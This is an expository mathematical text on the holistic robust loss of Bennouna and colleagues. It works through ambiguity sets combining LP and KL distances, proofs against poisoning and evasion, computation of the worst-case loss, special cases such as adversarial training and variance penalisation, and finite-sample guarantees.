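In the 2023 paper, the training data are sampled from the clean distribution $D$ and then poisoned by an attacker, while the test data are new draws from $D$ shifted by evasion. Getting from $D_n$ to $D_{\text{test}}$ therefore means going back through poisoning and sampling to $D$, then forward through evasion. This puts poisoning and evasion on opposite sides of the sampling step, but the set $\mathcal U_{\mathcal N,\alpha,r}$ has a single LP ball, which comes before the KL step.

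Bennouna and colleagues use a simplified picture to explain why one ball might be enough. If someone removed the poisoned points from the training set, restored the originals and then perturbed every point as the attacker would at test time, the result would look like a sample drawn from $D_{\text{test}}$. This sample would lie in the LP ball around $D_n$ and would differ from $D_{\text{test}}$ only by sampling error, which the KL ball accounts for.

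This account does not hold for continuous data. If brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, every exact value has probability zero. A sample puts positive weight on a few exact values, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite, however large the sample is.

The solution is to blur the sample slightly before applying the KL ball. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sample is 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. We can spread each point's weight evenly over the quarter of the interval that contains it. No mass moves by more than 0.15, and the blurred sample is exactly the uniform distribution, so the divergence falls from infinity to zero. Real samples are rarely so evenly spread, so blurring will usually leave some divergence.

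In the proof, the blurring step can move mass by up to a small distance $\delta$, and a fraction $\delta$ of it can move further. Let $\alpha'$ be a limit on the share of points that the attacker actually poisons, and let $\mathcal N'$ be the set of perturbations actually used at test time. Let $B(0,\delta)$ be the ball of radius $\delta$. The path from the training data to the test data has four steps.

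| Step | Allowed change |
|---|---|
| Undo the poisoning | An LP cost of at most $\alpha'$, with perturbation set $\{0\}$ |
| Blur the clean sample | An LP cost of at most $\delta$, with perturbation set $B(0,\delta)$ |
| Undo the sampling | A KL divergence of at most $r$ |
| Add the evasion | An LP cost of 0, with perturbation set $\mathcal N'$ |

Only the sample is random. With high probability, a suitable blurred version of it lies within KL radius $r$ of $D$. The limits on poisoning and evasion hold by assumption, so an attacker can wait until training is over and tailor the perturbations to the finished model without making the path less likely to exist.

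### Merging the LP steps

Two lemmas turn this path into the ambiguity set. One of them, Lemma C.1 in the 2023 paper, combines successive changes by adding their perturbation sets and adding their corruption fractions.

One half of its proof is a simple count. If at most 4% of the mass moves too far in one step and at most 2% in the next, then at least 94% stays within the limits in both steps. The total change for that mass is the sum of two allowed perturbations.

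The other half has to split a single change into two. Suppose that 6% of the mass moves outside $\mathcal N_1+\mathcal N_2$. For the remaining 94%, the change is the sum of an element of $\mathcal N_1$ and an element of $\mathcal N_2$, so the first step can apply one and the second step the other. The 6% has to make its long move in one of the two steps. A biased coin, independent of the data, assigns two thirds of it to the first step and one third to the second, which gives the required 4% and 2%.

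By this lemma, undoing the poisoning and blurring the sample together amount to one LP step with perturbation set $B(0,\delta)$ and fraction $\alpha'+\delta$. But the KL step still separates this LP step from the evasion step.

Lemma C.3 deals with this by exchanging the order of the two steps. It shows that, for any starting distribution and any bounded loss, the worst average loss is the same whether one perturbs the points within $\mathcal N'$ before or after applying the KL step.

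Suppose two images have equal weight. The worst perturbation raises the loss on image A from 1 to 6 and the loss on image B from 3 to 4, and no point in the data space has a loss above 6. A KL radius of about 0.087 allows one image's weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If evasion comes first, the losses become 6 and 4, and the worst weights put 0.7 on image A, for an average of 5.4. If the KL step comes first, the worst weights still put 0.7 on image A, even though its loss is only 1 at that point, because the maximum is taken over both steps together and evasion will raise that loss to 6. The worst average is again 5.4.

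The exchange works because the most damaging perturbation of a point does not depend on the point's weight, and raising the loss at some points cannot lower the worst average over a KL ball. The lemma compares only the worst-case losses, not the two sets of distributions themselves, but this is enough for an upper bound on the test loss.

After the exchange, all the LP steps come before the KL step. Lemma C.1 then merges the LP steps into one, with perturbation set $\mathcal N'+B(0,\delta)$ and fraction $\alpha'+\delta$. If $\mathcal N$ contains this set and $\alpha$ is at least this fraction, the HR loss covers all the steps. For instance, if the attacker poisons at most 5% of the training points and changes each test pixel by at most $8/255$, and $\delta=0.001$, then $\alpha=0.051$ and a radius of $8/255+0.001$ are enough. The real attacks have to stay strictly inside the limits to leave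 room for the blurring.

### When the noise is in the training data

The 2022 paper defines the same ambiguity set but uses $\mathcal N$ differently. The clean distribution produces a sample, noise within $\mathcal N$ perturbs the sampled points, and an attack or accident then replaces some of them with arbitrary data. The decision-maker sees the resulting data. The loss of a decision depends on the clean distribution, with no evasion afterwards.

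This version has a simpler proof. Noise and corruption both affect the training data after sampling, so Theorem 2.1 covers them in one LP step. The blurring step still adds a little to $\mathcal N$ and $\alpha$, but the proof does not require exchanging the LP and KL steps.

If the training and test images are both noisy, the exchange lemma moves the test noise to the same side as the training noise, and the composition lemma adds the two sets. The blurring again adds a small margin.

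The direction of the noise can matter too. Suppose a dirty lens darkens images by up to 5 steps of brightness and never lightens them. If it darkened the training images, the clean images are lighter than the observed ones, so the worst case has to allow the training images to become lighter. If it will darken the test images instead, the worst case has to allow images to become darker. For this reason, the 2022 paper subtracts the noise when it defines the inflated loss, and the 2023 paper adds it. Norm balls are symmetric, so the sign doesn't matter for them, but developers who use a one-sided $\mathcal N$ have to choose the correct sign.

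### Attackers who see the sample and attackers who do not

Both papers mainly consider adaptive adversaries, who look at the sample before corrupting it. For example, someone with access to a company's stored photographs could pick the 500 whose replacement would do the most damage. An oblivious adversary corrupts the source before sampling, for example by putting fake pictures online without knowing which ones a company will later download.

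The difference reverses the order of the two steps. An adaptive adversary acts after sampling, so going back from the training data means undoing the corruption and then the sampling, with the LP step followed by the KL step. An oblivious adversary acts before sampling, so going back means undoing the sampling first. Bennouna and colleagues therefore define a second ambiguity set for oblivious adversaries:

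$$\{Q:\ \text{some } D' \text{ has } \mathrm{KL}(D_n,D')\le r \text{ and } \mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(D',Q)\le\alpha\}.$$

Theorem 2.1 relates the clean sample to the corrupted sample if the adversary is adaptive, and the clean source to the corrupted source if the adversary is oblivious.

Evasion and the KL step could be applied in either order because evasion never moves mass outside $\mathcal N$. The order matters when the corruption fraction is positive. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, the set for adaptive adversaries allows 20.6% of the mass to reach the worst point. In the set for oblivious adversaries, the KL step can move 9.5% there and the LP step another 5%, for a total of 14.5%. This total is lower because the KL step comes first and cannot enlarge the share that the LP step moves. In this example, developers who are sure that an attacker never sees the sample can use a less pessimistic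 loss.

However, Bennouna and colleagues prove weaker results for that loss:

- The upper bound holds for each model fixed in advance, with high probability, but they do not prove that it holds for all models at once. This is a serious limitation, because training uses the data to choose the model. If there are only finitely many models to choose from, adding up their failure probabilities gives a bound for all of them. If the parameters lie in a compact set, a fine enough grid of models can play the same role.
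- The result is asymptotic. It describes how fast the probability of failure falls as the sample grows, and it gives no explicit bound for 10,000 points. Bennouna and colleagues attribute both of these gaps to the lack of a finite-sample version of a result from probability theory that they use for adaptive adversaries.
- They do not show that the loss is the smallest one with its guarantee, as they do for adaptive adversaries.

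The theorem for oblivious adversaries has one small advantage. It requires no margin, so the noise may fill the whole of $\mathcal N$ and the probability of corruption may equal $\alpha$.

Developers who want a bound for all models at once can treat an oblivious adversary as an adaptive one and raise $\alpha$ a little to allow for samples that contain more fakes than average. This makes the loss more pessimistic.

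Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether every algorithm that copes with oblivious adversaries has a counterpart that does about as well against adaptive ones. They proved this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, and for all algorithms when the adversary can only add points. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to all algorithms and all types of corruption, provided that the sample size can grow by a polynomial factor.

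The method is to collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary sees the larger sample but cannot tell which points the algorithm will use, so it loses most of the benefit of seeing the data.

The two ambiguity sets are still not interchangeable, because this equivalence concerns whether a task is possible with enough data, while the HR loss has to give a useful bound for the data at hand. For example, if the larger sample size had to be the square of the smaller one, developers with 10,000 photographs could train on only 100 of them, and the sampling error would increase about tenfold. For a data set of fixed size, it can therefore be better to train on everything and use the set for adaptive adversaries, even though that set is more pessimistic about corruption.

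## Computing the worst-case loss

The ambiguity set $\mathcal U_{\mathcal N,\alpha,r}(D_n)$ contains infinitely many distributions, but Bennouna and colleagues prove that at least one worst-case distribution puts all its weight on slightly perturbed training points and one extra point, where the model's loss is highest over the whole data space. For a fixed model, computing the HR loss therefore takes one sort and a search over a single number.

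### The procedure

Let $M=\max_z\ell(\theta,z)$ be the largest possible loss of the model.

1. Compute the inflated loss $\ell^{\mathcal N}(\theta,z_i)$ of every training point.
2. Sort the inflated losses from lowest to highest.
3. Replace the lowest share $\alpha$ of them with $M$, and call the resulting losses $a_1,\dots,a_n$.
4. Search for the number $\eta$, at or above $M$, that minimises the expression in

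$$L_{\text{HR}}(\theta)=\min_{\eta\ge M}\Big\{\eta-e^{-r}\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(\eta-a_i)\Big)\Big\}.$$

If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, step 3 splits one point. With ten points and $\alpha=0.15$, it replaces the lowest loss with $M$ and moves half the weight of the second lowest to $M$. The sum in step 4 then uses the unequal weights. The number $\eta$ is only an auxiliary variable for this calculation and is unrelated to the step size of the PGD attack.

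Theorem 2.4 of the 2022 paper covers the first three steps, which give the worst case over the LP ball. Lemmas 3.5 and 3.6 justify step 4, which adds the KL ball. If $r=0$, developers can skip step 4 and take the ordinary average of $a_1,\dots,a_n$.

### An example with ten points

Suppose ten training points have the losses in the first column below, the largest possible loss is 2, $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0.05$.

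| Loss | Inflated loss | After replacement | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 21.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.8% |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.9% |

The average loss is 0.30 before inflation and 0.42 after. Since $\alpha n=1$, step 3 replaces one loss of 0.1 with a loss of 2, which raises the average to 0.61.

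Step 4 gives 2 at $\eta=2$, about 0.826 at $\eta=2.5$, 0.808 at $\eta=3.07$ and 0.825 at $\eta=4$. The minimum is at about $\eta=3.07$, so the HR loss is about 0.81. The last column shows the weights that produce this average. The KL step roughly doubles the weight of the worst point, slightly raises the weight of the point with a loss of 1.0, and lowers most of the other weights.

The expression is convex in $\eta$, so a bisection search finds the minimum quickly. Lemma 3.6 also limits the range to search. If $\bar a$ is the average after replacement, the best $\eta$ is at most

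$$\frac{M-e^{-r}\bar a}{1-e^{-r}},$$

or about 29 in this example. A larger $\eta$ would give a value above $M$, and no average loss can be that high.

### Why the lowest losses go first

Replacing a loss of 0.1 with 2 adds 1.9 to the total, while replacing a loss of 1.0 adds only 1. If step 3 had replaced the highest inflated loss, the average would have been 0.52 instead of 0.61.

This choice also makes sense for poisoning. Developers are most misled when the model fits a fake training point well but would do very badly on the genuine point it replaced. A point with a low loss could be such a fake, so the worst-case calculation treats it as one. Outlier-resistant methods, by contrast, tend to distrust points with a high loss.

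Theorem 2.4 states the result of the first three steps as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}+\alpha M,$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}$, the conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the highest share $1-\alpha$ of the inflated losses. In the example, the nine highest average about 0.456, and $0.9\times0.456+0.1\times2=0.61$.

To see that no distribution in the LP ball does worse, take any plan that moves a share $\alpha'\le\alpha$ of the mass outside $\mathcal N$. That mass has a loss of at most $M$. The rest stays within $\mathcal N$, so its loss is at most the inflated loss of the point it came from, and this bound is greatest when the remaining mass comes from the points with the highest inflated losses. Raising $\alpha'$ to $\alpha$ cannot reduce the combined total, because it replaces inflated losses with $M$, which is at least as large.

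Step 2 has to sort by the inflated losses. An image near the boundary between two classes can have a low loss before it is perturbed and a high loss after a tiny perturbation. If step 2 sorted by the original losses, it might replace this image even when replacing another would raise the overall loss more.

### Why the two worst cases can follow one another

The ambiguity set lets the intermediate distribution $D'$ be anything in the LP ball. The $D'$ with the highest average loss might not give the highest loss after the KL step. A distribution with a lower average but more extreme losses could have a higher average after reweighting.

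Lemma 3.5 rules this out. For any threshold $t$ below $M$, the largest share of mass that a distribution in the LP ball can have above $t$ is the share of inflated losses above $t$ plus $\alpha$, capped at 1. The distribution from step 3 reaches this limit at every threshold. For $t=0.55$, three of the ten inflated losses are above $t$, so the limit is 40%, and four of the ten losses are above $t$ after replacement. Every other distribution in the LP ball therefore has equal or lower losses at each rank, and lowering losses cannot raise the worst average over a KL ball.

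The formula in step 4 follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Let $P$ be any distribution in the KL ball around the result of step 3, and let $p_i$ be the weight it gives to the point with loss $a_i$. Then, for any $\eta\ge M$,

$$\eta-\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(\eta-a_i)\;\ge\;\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(np_i(\eta-a_i)\big)\Big)\;\ge\;e^{-r}\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(\eta-a_i)\Big).$$

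The first inequality omits the terms for any weight that $P$ places on other points. These terms cannot be negative because $\eta$ is at least as large as every possible loss. The second holds because the average of the numbers $np_i(\eta-a_i)$ is at least their geometric mean. The third uses the KL limit, which for equal weights $1/n$ is $-\frac1n\sum_i\log(np_i)\le r$.

Rearranging shows that the average loss under $P$ is at most the expression in step 4, whichever $\eta$ we choose, and the lowest of these bounds is exact. The arithmetic and geometric means are equal only if $p_i(\eta-a_i)$ is the same for every point, so the worst-case weights are proportional to $1/(\eta-a_i)$. In the example, the worst point's loss is 1.07 below $\eta$ and the loss of 0.1 is 2.97 below it, so the worst point gets about 2.8 times as much weight as the point with a loss of 0.1.

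The computed HR loss rises with each individual loss, and adding a constant to all the losses, including $M$, adds the same constant to the HR loss. So if an imperfect PGD attack underestimates each inflated loss by at most 0.05 and $M$ is correct, the computed HR loss is too low by at most 0.05.

### Weight on outcomes nobody has observed

With $\alpha=0$, step 3 replaces nothing. No training point in the example has a loss of 2, but the KL step can still put weight on that loss. The minimum is now at $\eta=2$, the lowest value allowed, where the HR loss is about 0.53. The ten training points have a total weight of 97.2%, and the remaining 2.8% goes to the unobserved worst point.

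This is possible because the candidate test distribution is the second argument of the KL divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes a classification in which "popping" means raising an outcome's probability from zero and "suppressing" means lowering it to zero. Total variation allows both. KL with its arguments in the usual order allows only suppressing. The HR loss reverses that order, so its KL step allows only popping.

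Reversing the arguments also changes the form of the weights. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) gives each observed point a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ produces a more pessimistic result.

In the HR loss, the unobserved point gets weight only if the KL radius $r$ exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.022 in the example. Below it, raising the weights of the observed high-loss points increases the expected loss more. If the largest possible loss were 10 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.0005, because weight on the unobserved point would add more to the expected loss.

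If the sample contains a point with the largest possible loss, the worst-case distribution needs no weight on an unobserved point with the same loss. Moving that weight to the observed point leaves the average loss unchanged and reduces the divergence. The same holds whenever $\alpha$ is positive, because step 3 puts mass on the worst point before the KL step.

### How the result depends on the largest possible loss

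The next table keeps the ten inflated losses and changes only $M$.

| Largest possible loss | $\alpha=0.1$, $r=0$ | $\alpha=0$, $r=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.1$, $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 10.41 | 5.28 | 22.4 |

The HR loss in the last column rises from 0.81 to 22.4, even though the training data are the same in each row. If the loss is unbounded, the HR loss is infinite for every model, so minimizing it cannot distinguish between models. Setting $\alpha=0$ does not fix this if $r$ is positive, because the KL step can also move mass to the worst point.

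Bennouna and colleagues avoid this by assuming a continuous loss and a compact data space (closed and bounded, for numerical data). Developers can also cap the loss. For example, if a classifier never gives any label a probability below 0.0001, its cross-entropy is at most about 9.2. The cap belongs in the definition of the model or the loss, because the upper bound applies only to the loss used in the calculation. If developers cap the training loss at 2 but measure an uncapped loss at test time, the test loss may exceed the bound.

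The largest possible loss usually depends on $\theta$, so training penalizes models for which it is large. If it is the same constant for all models, the term $\alpha M$ in Theorem 2.4 does not affect which model is best when $r=0$. The corruption fraction then affects the choice of model only because the average leaves out the lowest inflated losses.

### The finite optimisation problem

Theorem 3.3 expresses the same calculation as a problem that a standard solver can handle. It makes every step of the attack visible:

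$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{p,q,s}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\ell^{\mathcal N}(\theta,z_i)+p_0M\\
\text{subject to}\quad & q_i+s_i=\tfrac1n\ \ (i=1,\dots,n),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\le\alpha,\\
& \sum_{i=0}^n q_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^n p_i=1,\\
& \sum_{i=0}^n q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\le r,\qquad p,q,s\ge0.
\end{aligned}$$

The index 0 stands for the point with the largest possible loss. Each training point starts with weight $1/n$.

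| Variable | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $s_i$ | Weight that moves from training point $i$ to the worst point | 0.1 for one point with inflated loss 0.1, otherwise 0 |
| $q_i$ | Weight that stays with point $i$, perturbed within $\mathcal N$ | 0 for the replaced point, 0.1 for the other nine |
| $q_0$ | Weight of the worst point after the LP step | 0.1 |
| $p_i$ | Weight of perturbed point $i$ after the KL step | 0 for the replaced point, 0.076 to 0.109 for the others |
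| $p_0$ | Weight of the worst point after the KL step | 0.211 |

The KL constraint is the only nonlinear one. To pass it to a solver, we introduce numbers $t_0,\dots,t_n$ whose sum is at most $r$ and require $q_ie^{-t_i/q_i}\le p_i$ for each $i$, which is equivalent to $t_i\ge q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$. Constraints of this form define an exponential cone, a convex set that several solvers support directly.

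For a single model, the sort and the search for $\eta$ are simpler than this problem. Training is harder, because it minimises over $\theta$ what the problem above maximises over the weights. Theorem 3.4 turns the maximum into a minimum. For $r>0$, the HR loss equals

$$\begin{aligned}
\inf_{w,\lambda,\beta,\eta}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i+\lambda(r-1)+\beta\alpha+\eta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w_i\ge\lambda\log\frac{\lambda}{\eta-\ell^{\mathcal N}(\theta,z_i)}\ \ (i=1,\dots,n),\\
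& w_i\ge\lambda\log\frac{\lambda}{\eta-M}-\beta\ \ (i=1,\dots,n),\\
& \eta\ge M,\quad\lambda\ge0,\quad\beta\ge0.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the dual problem. Its variables act as prices for the limits in the first problem:

- $\lambda$ is the price of the KL radius. It is about 2.26 in the example, so raising $r$ by 0.01 raises the HR loss by roughly 0.02.
- $\beta$ is the price of corruption. It is about 2.31, so raising $\alpha$ by 0.01 also adds roughly 0.02.
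- $\eta$ is the price of the requirement that the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. It is the same number as in step 4, about 3.07.
- $w_i$ is the contribution of training point $i$. The first constraint covers the case where the point keeps its inflated loss, and the second the case where an attacker pays $\beta$ to replace it. At the minimum, $w_i$ equals the larger of the two.

Developers can now minimise over $\theta$ and the four kinds of dual variable together. If the loss is convex in $\theta$ for each data point, this joint problem is convex and a solver can find the best model. The problem is not convex for neural networks.

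Bennouna and colleagues conclude that minimising the HR loss is no harder than adversarial training if one can evaluate the inflated loss. This is true of the KL and LP steps, but it leaves out finding $M$. An attack on one image searches only a small neighbourhood of that image, whereas $M$ is a maximum over every image and label in the data space. For a neural network, Bennouna and colleagues use the highest inflated loss in the current minibatch, which can be much lower than $M$.

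The worst-case loss over the ambiguity set for oblivious adversaries is also the solution to a finite problem, with a similar dual. In the ten-point example, the KL step comes first and gives a loss of 0.525. Moving 10% of the mass from a loss of 0.1 to a loss of 2 then adds 0.19, for a total of about 0.72. The worst-case loss for adaptive adversaries was 0.81.

### Familiar losses as special cases

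Some settings reproduce existing losses, exactly or approximately. In the table, $e_i=|\theta^\top x_i-y_i|$ is the absolute error of a linear regression, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum Euclidean length of an input perturbation.

| Known method | Setting | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\alpha=0$, $r=0$ | Average inflated loss |
| Total variation DRO | $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, $r=0$ | Average loss after replacing the lowest share $\alpha$ with $M$ |
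| KL-DRO | $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, $\alpha=0$ | The formula in step 4, applied to the original losses |
| Norm-regularised L1 regression | Absolute error, $\alpha=0$, $r=0$ | $\frac1n\sum_i e_i+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ |
| Near relative of the soft-margin support vector machine | Hinge loss, $\alpha=0$, $r=0$ | $\frac1n\sum_i\max\{1-y_i(\theta^\top x_i-b)+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2,\,0\}$ |
| Variance penalisation | $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, $\alpha=0$, $r=r'/n$ | Approximately the average loss plus $\sqrt{2r'\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$ |

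The ten original losses average 0.30. For these losses, adversarial training gives 0.42, total variation DRO with $\alpha=0.1$ gives about 0.50, and KL-DRO with $r=0.05$ gives 0.40.

### Linear regression in full

L1 regression fits a vector of coefficients $\theta$ by minimising the average absolute error. Suppose that the inputs $x_i$ are noisy, with errors of length at most $\epsilon$, and the responses $y_i$ are exact. For any permitted perturbation $\delta$,

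$$|\theta^\top(x_i+\delta)-y_i|\;\le\;|\theta^\top x_i-y_i|+|\theta^\top\delta|\;\le\;e_i+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2.$$

The first step is the triangle inequality and the second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The perturbation $\delta=\pm\epsilon\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ reaches the limit if its sign matches that of $\theta^\top x_i-y_i$. The inflated loss is therefore exactly $e_i+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$. The second term is the same for every point, so the average inflated loss is

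$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2.$$

For example, with $\theta=(3,4)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the norm is 5 and each error grows by 0.5. Penalising large coefficients therefore has the same effect as preparing for the worst small change to each input. Bennouna and colleagues call this penalty ridge regularisation, although that name usually refers to a penalty on the squared norm.

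The shape of $\mathcal N$ determines which norm appears in the penalty. If the noise can change each coordinate of $x_i$ by up to $\epsilon$, the penalty is $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the response is also uncertain by up to $\epsilon_y$, every inflated loss grows by $\epsilon_y$, which raises the average but does not change which $\theta$ is best.

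Protection against corruption requires a bounded data space. Bennouna and colleagues allow each observed input to move by up to $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$ while its response stays the same. By the calculation above, the largest possible loss is then $M=\max_i e_i+\epsilon'\lVert\theta\rVert_2$. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number and $e_{(1)}\le\dots\le e_{(n)}$ are the sorted errors, the first three steps give

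$$\frac1n\sum_{i=\alpha n+1}^{n}e_{(i)}+\alpha\max_i e_i+\big[(1-\alpha)\epsilon+\alpha\epsilon'\big]\lVert\theta\rVert_2.$$

Suppose the errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the norm of $\theta$ is 2, $\alpha=0.25$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\epsilon'=0.5$. The inflated losses are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and $M=1.8$. Replacing the smallest loss, 0.4, with $M$ gives an average of 1.05, compared with 0.5 for ordinary L1 regression. This data space pairs each response only with inputs near those where it was observed, so it does not cover arbitrarily wrong responses. Covering them would require a larger space and a larger $M$.

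For $r>0$, we apply step 4 to these losses. If $\epsilon'=\epsilon$, every loss, including $M$, contains the same term $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, so the HR loss is this term plus the HR loss of the unperturbed errors, with $\max_i e_i$ as the largest possible loss. If $\epsilon'>\epsilon$, the HR loss no longer splits this way, but we can substitute $e_i+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ and $M$ into the dual. Both expressions are convex in $\theta$, so this gives a single convex problem in $\theta$ and the dual variables.

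### Support vector machines

A linear classifier predicts one of two labels, $y=1$ or $y=-1$, from the sign of $\theta^\top x-b$. Its hinge loss is $\max\{1-y(\theta^\top x-b),0\}$, which is zero only if the point is on the correct side by a sufficient margin. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can reduce $y(\theta^\top x-b)$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, which gives the inflated loss in the table.

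A soft-margin support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm, often squared. The HR version puts the norm inside the hinge loss's maximum. If $y(\theta^\top x-b)=3$ and $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2=0.5$, the inflated loss is zero, since no permitted perturbation brings the point close enough to the boundary to incur a loss. A separate penalty of $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ would still add 0.5 to the objective. The two versions agree when $y(\theta^\top x-b)\le1$ for every training point, because neither maximum then replaces a negative value with zero.

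When $\alpha>0$, $r=0$ and $M$ is treated as a constant, the classifier minimises the average of the largest fraction $1-\alpha$ of the inflated hinge losses. Bennouna and colleagues identify this with the established $\nu$-support vector machine.

In an example with 25 points and a one-to-four imbalance between the classes, the worst-case weights shift towards the smaller class as $r$ rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.5. The worst-case weights change with the current classifier's errors, whereas common remedies for imbalance fix the class weights in advance.

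### Variance penalisation

When $r$ is small, the best $\eta$ is far above all the losses, and the formula in step 4 becomes much simpler. Let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the losses, and write $\eta=m+c$ with $c$ large. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(\eta-\ell_i)\approx\log c-\frac{v}{2c^2}.$$

The expression to minimise is then approximately $m+cr+v/(2c)$. Its minimum is at $c=\sqrt{v/(2r)}$, where it equals

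$$m+\sqrt{2rv}.$$

Van Parys and colleagues likewise found that the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the losses. Setting $r=r'/n$ gives the last row of the table of special cases. The penalty is then one standard error of the average loss when $r'=1/2$ and two when $r'=2$.

The ten original losses have a variance of 0.058. At $r=0.005$, the approximation gives 0.324 and the exact formula gives 0.325. At $r=0.05$, they give 0.376 and 0.401. The approximation is too low at $r=0.05$ partly because it leaves out the unobserved worst point, which receives weight at that radius but not at $r=0.005$.

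Other smooth f-divergences give the same penalty as KL at small radii, up to a constant factor. This follows from the second-order expansion in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), which covers general f-divergences and depends on the chosen divergence only through the curvature at 1 of the function that defines it.

The exact formula still has an advantage for training. The worst average over a KL ball is convex in $\theta$ whenever the individual losses are, and it never rises when one of them falls. The standard deviation of the losses is generally not convex, even if each loss is, so adding it can turn a convex problem into one with several local minima. It can also penalise a model for doing unusually well on a few points, since a low loss far from the average raises the variance.

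## What the guarantee on test loss promises

Bennouna and colleagues prove that the HR loss is an upper bound on the test loss for all models at once, except with a probability that falls exponentially as the training set grows. Their proof gives a formula for this probability, so we can calculate how much data is needed for the guarantee to be meaningful.

### An asymptotic theorem and a finite-sample one

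Theorem 4.1 of the 2023 paper assumes that the clean training points are independent draws from $D$, that an attacker poisons less than a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and that the test perturbations stay within a compact set in the interior of $\mathcal N$. Then

$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{HR}}(\theta)\ge L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\ \text{for every }\theta\big)\;\ge\;1-e^{-rn+O(1)}.$$

The $O(1)$ term is a number that does not grow with $n$. It can be very large, so the theorem gives no definite guarantee for 10,000 photographs.

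The ordinary training loss has no such property, even for a model chosen before anyone saw the data. Van Parys and colleagues show that the average loss over a sample can fall below the true average about half the time, however large the sample is.

Theorem C.4 replaces the unknown constant with an explicit one. It requires a margin $\delta>0$ between the real attack and the limits set by the developers. If the attacker poisons at most a fraction $\alpha'$ with $\alpha'+\delta\le\alpha$, and the test perturbations lie in a set $\mathcal N'$ with $\mathcal N'+B(0,\delta)\subseteq\mathcal N$, then for every $n\ge1$

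$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{HR}}(\theta)\ge L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\ \text{for every }\theta\big)\;\ge\;1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}e^{-rn}.$$

Here $m$ is the covering number of the data space, the smallest number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover it. With $\delta=0.1$, five intervals of length 0.2 cover the numbers from 0 to 1, so $m=5$. The $O(1)$ in Theorem 4.1 is $m\log(4/\delta)$, which grows as the real attack gets closer to the limits and $\delta$ shrinks.

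Theorem 3.1 of the 2022 paper gives the same kind of guarantee, with the same finite-sample formula, when the noise is in the training data.

### Sanov's theorem

The factor $e^{-rn}$ comes from Sanov's theorem, which describes how unlikely a misleading sample is. Suppose first that a data point can take only $k$ different values. Let $A$ be a set of distributions that all have a KL divergence of at least $r$ from $D$. Van Parys and colleagues use the finite version of the theorem:

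$$\Pr(D_n\in A)\le(n+1)^k e^{-rn}.$$

The proof starts by counting the possible empirical distributions. Each of the $k$ values occurs between 0 and $n$ times, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$. The chance of drawing any particular one, $P$, is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P,D)}$. Adding these chances over the members of $A$ gives the bound.

For example, if a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and at least 60% or at most 40% of the tosses are heads, the divergence is at least 0.0201. The bound on the chance of this is $1001^2e^{-20.1}\approx0.002$, while the true chance is less than one in a billion. The factor $1001^2$ is much larger than it needs to be, but with enough tosses the exponential outweighs the factor in front.

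When there are finitely many possible data points, a plain KL ball is enough to handle sampling error. It contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-(n+1)^ke^{-rn}$, and when it does, the bound on the loss holds for every model.

### Why a plain KL ball fails for continuous data

The KL divergence from a sample to any continuous distribution is infinite, so if the true distribution has a density, a KL ball around the sample contains it with probability 0 (*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, 2015).

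Bennouna and colleagues note that, for one fixed model, the worst-case loss over the KL ball is still an upper bound on the test loss with high probability. Only the model's losses matter in that case, so we can sort them into a few narrow bins and treat each bin as one possible value.

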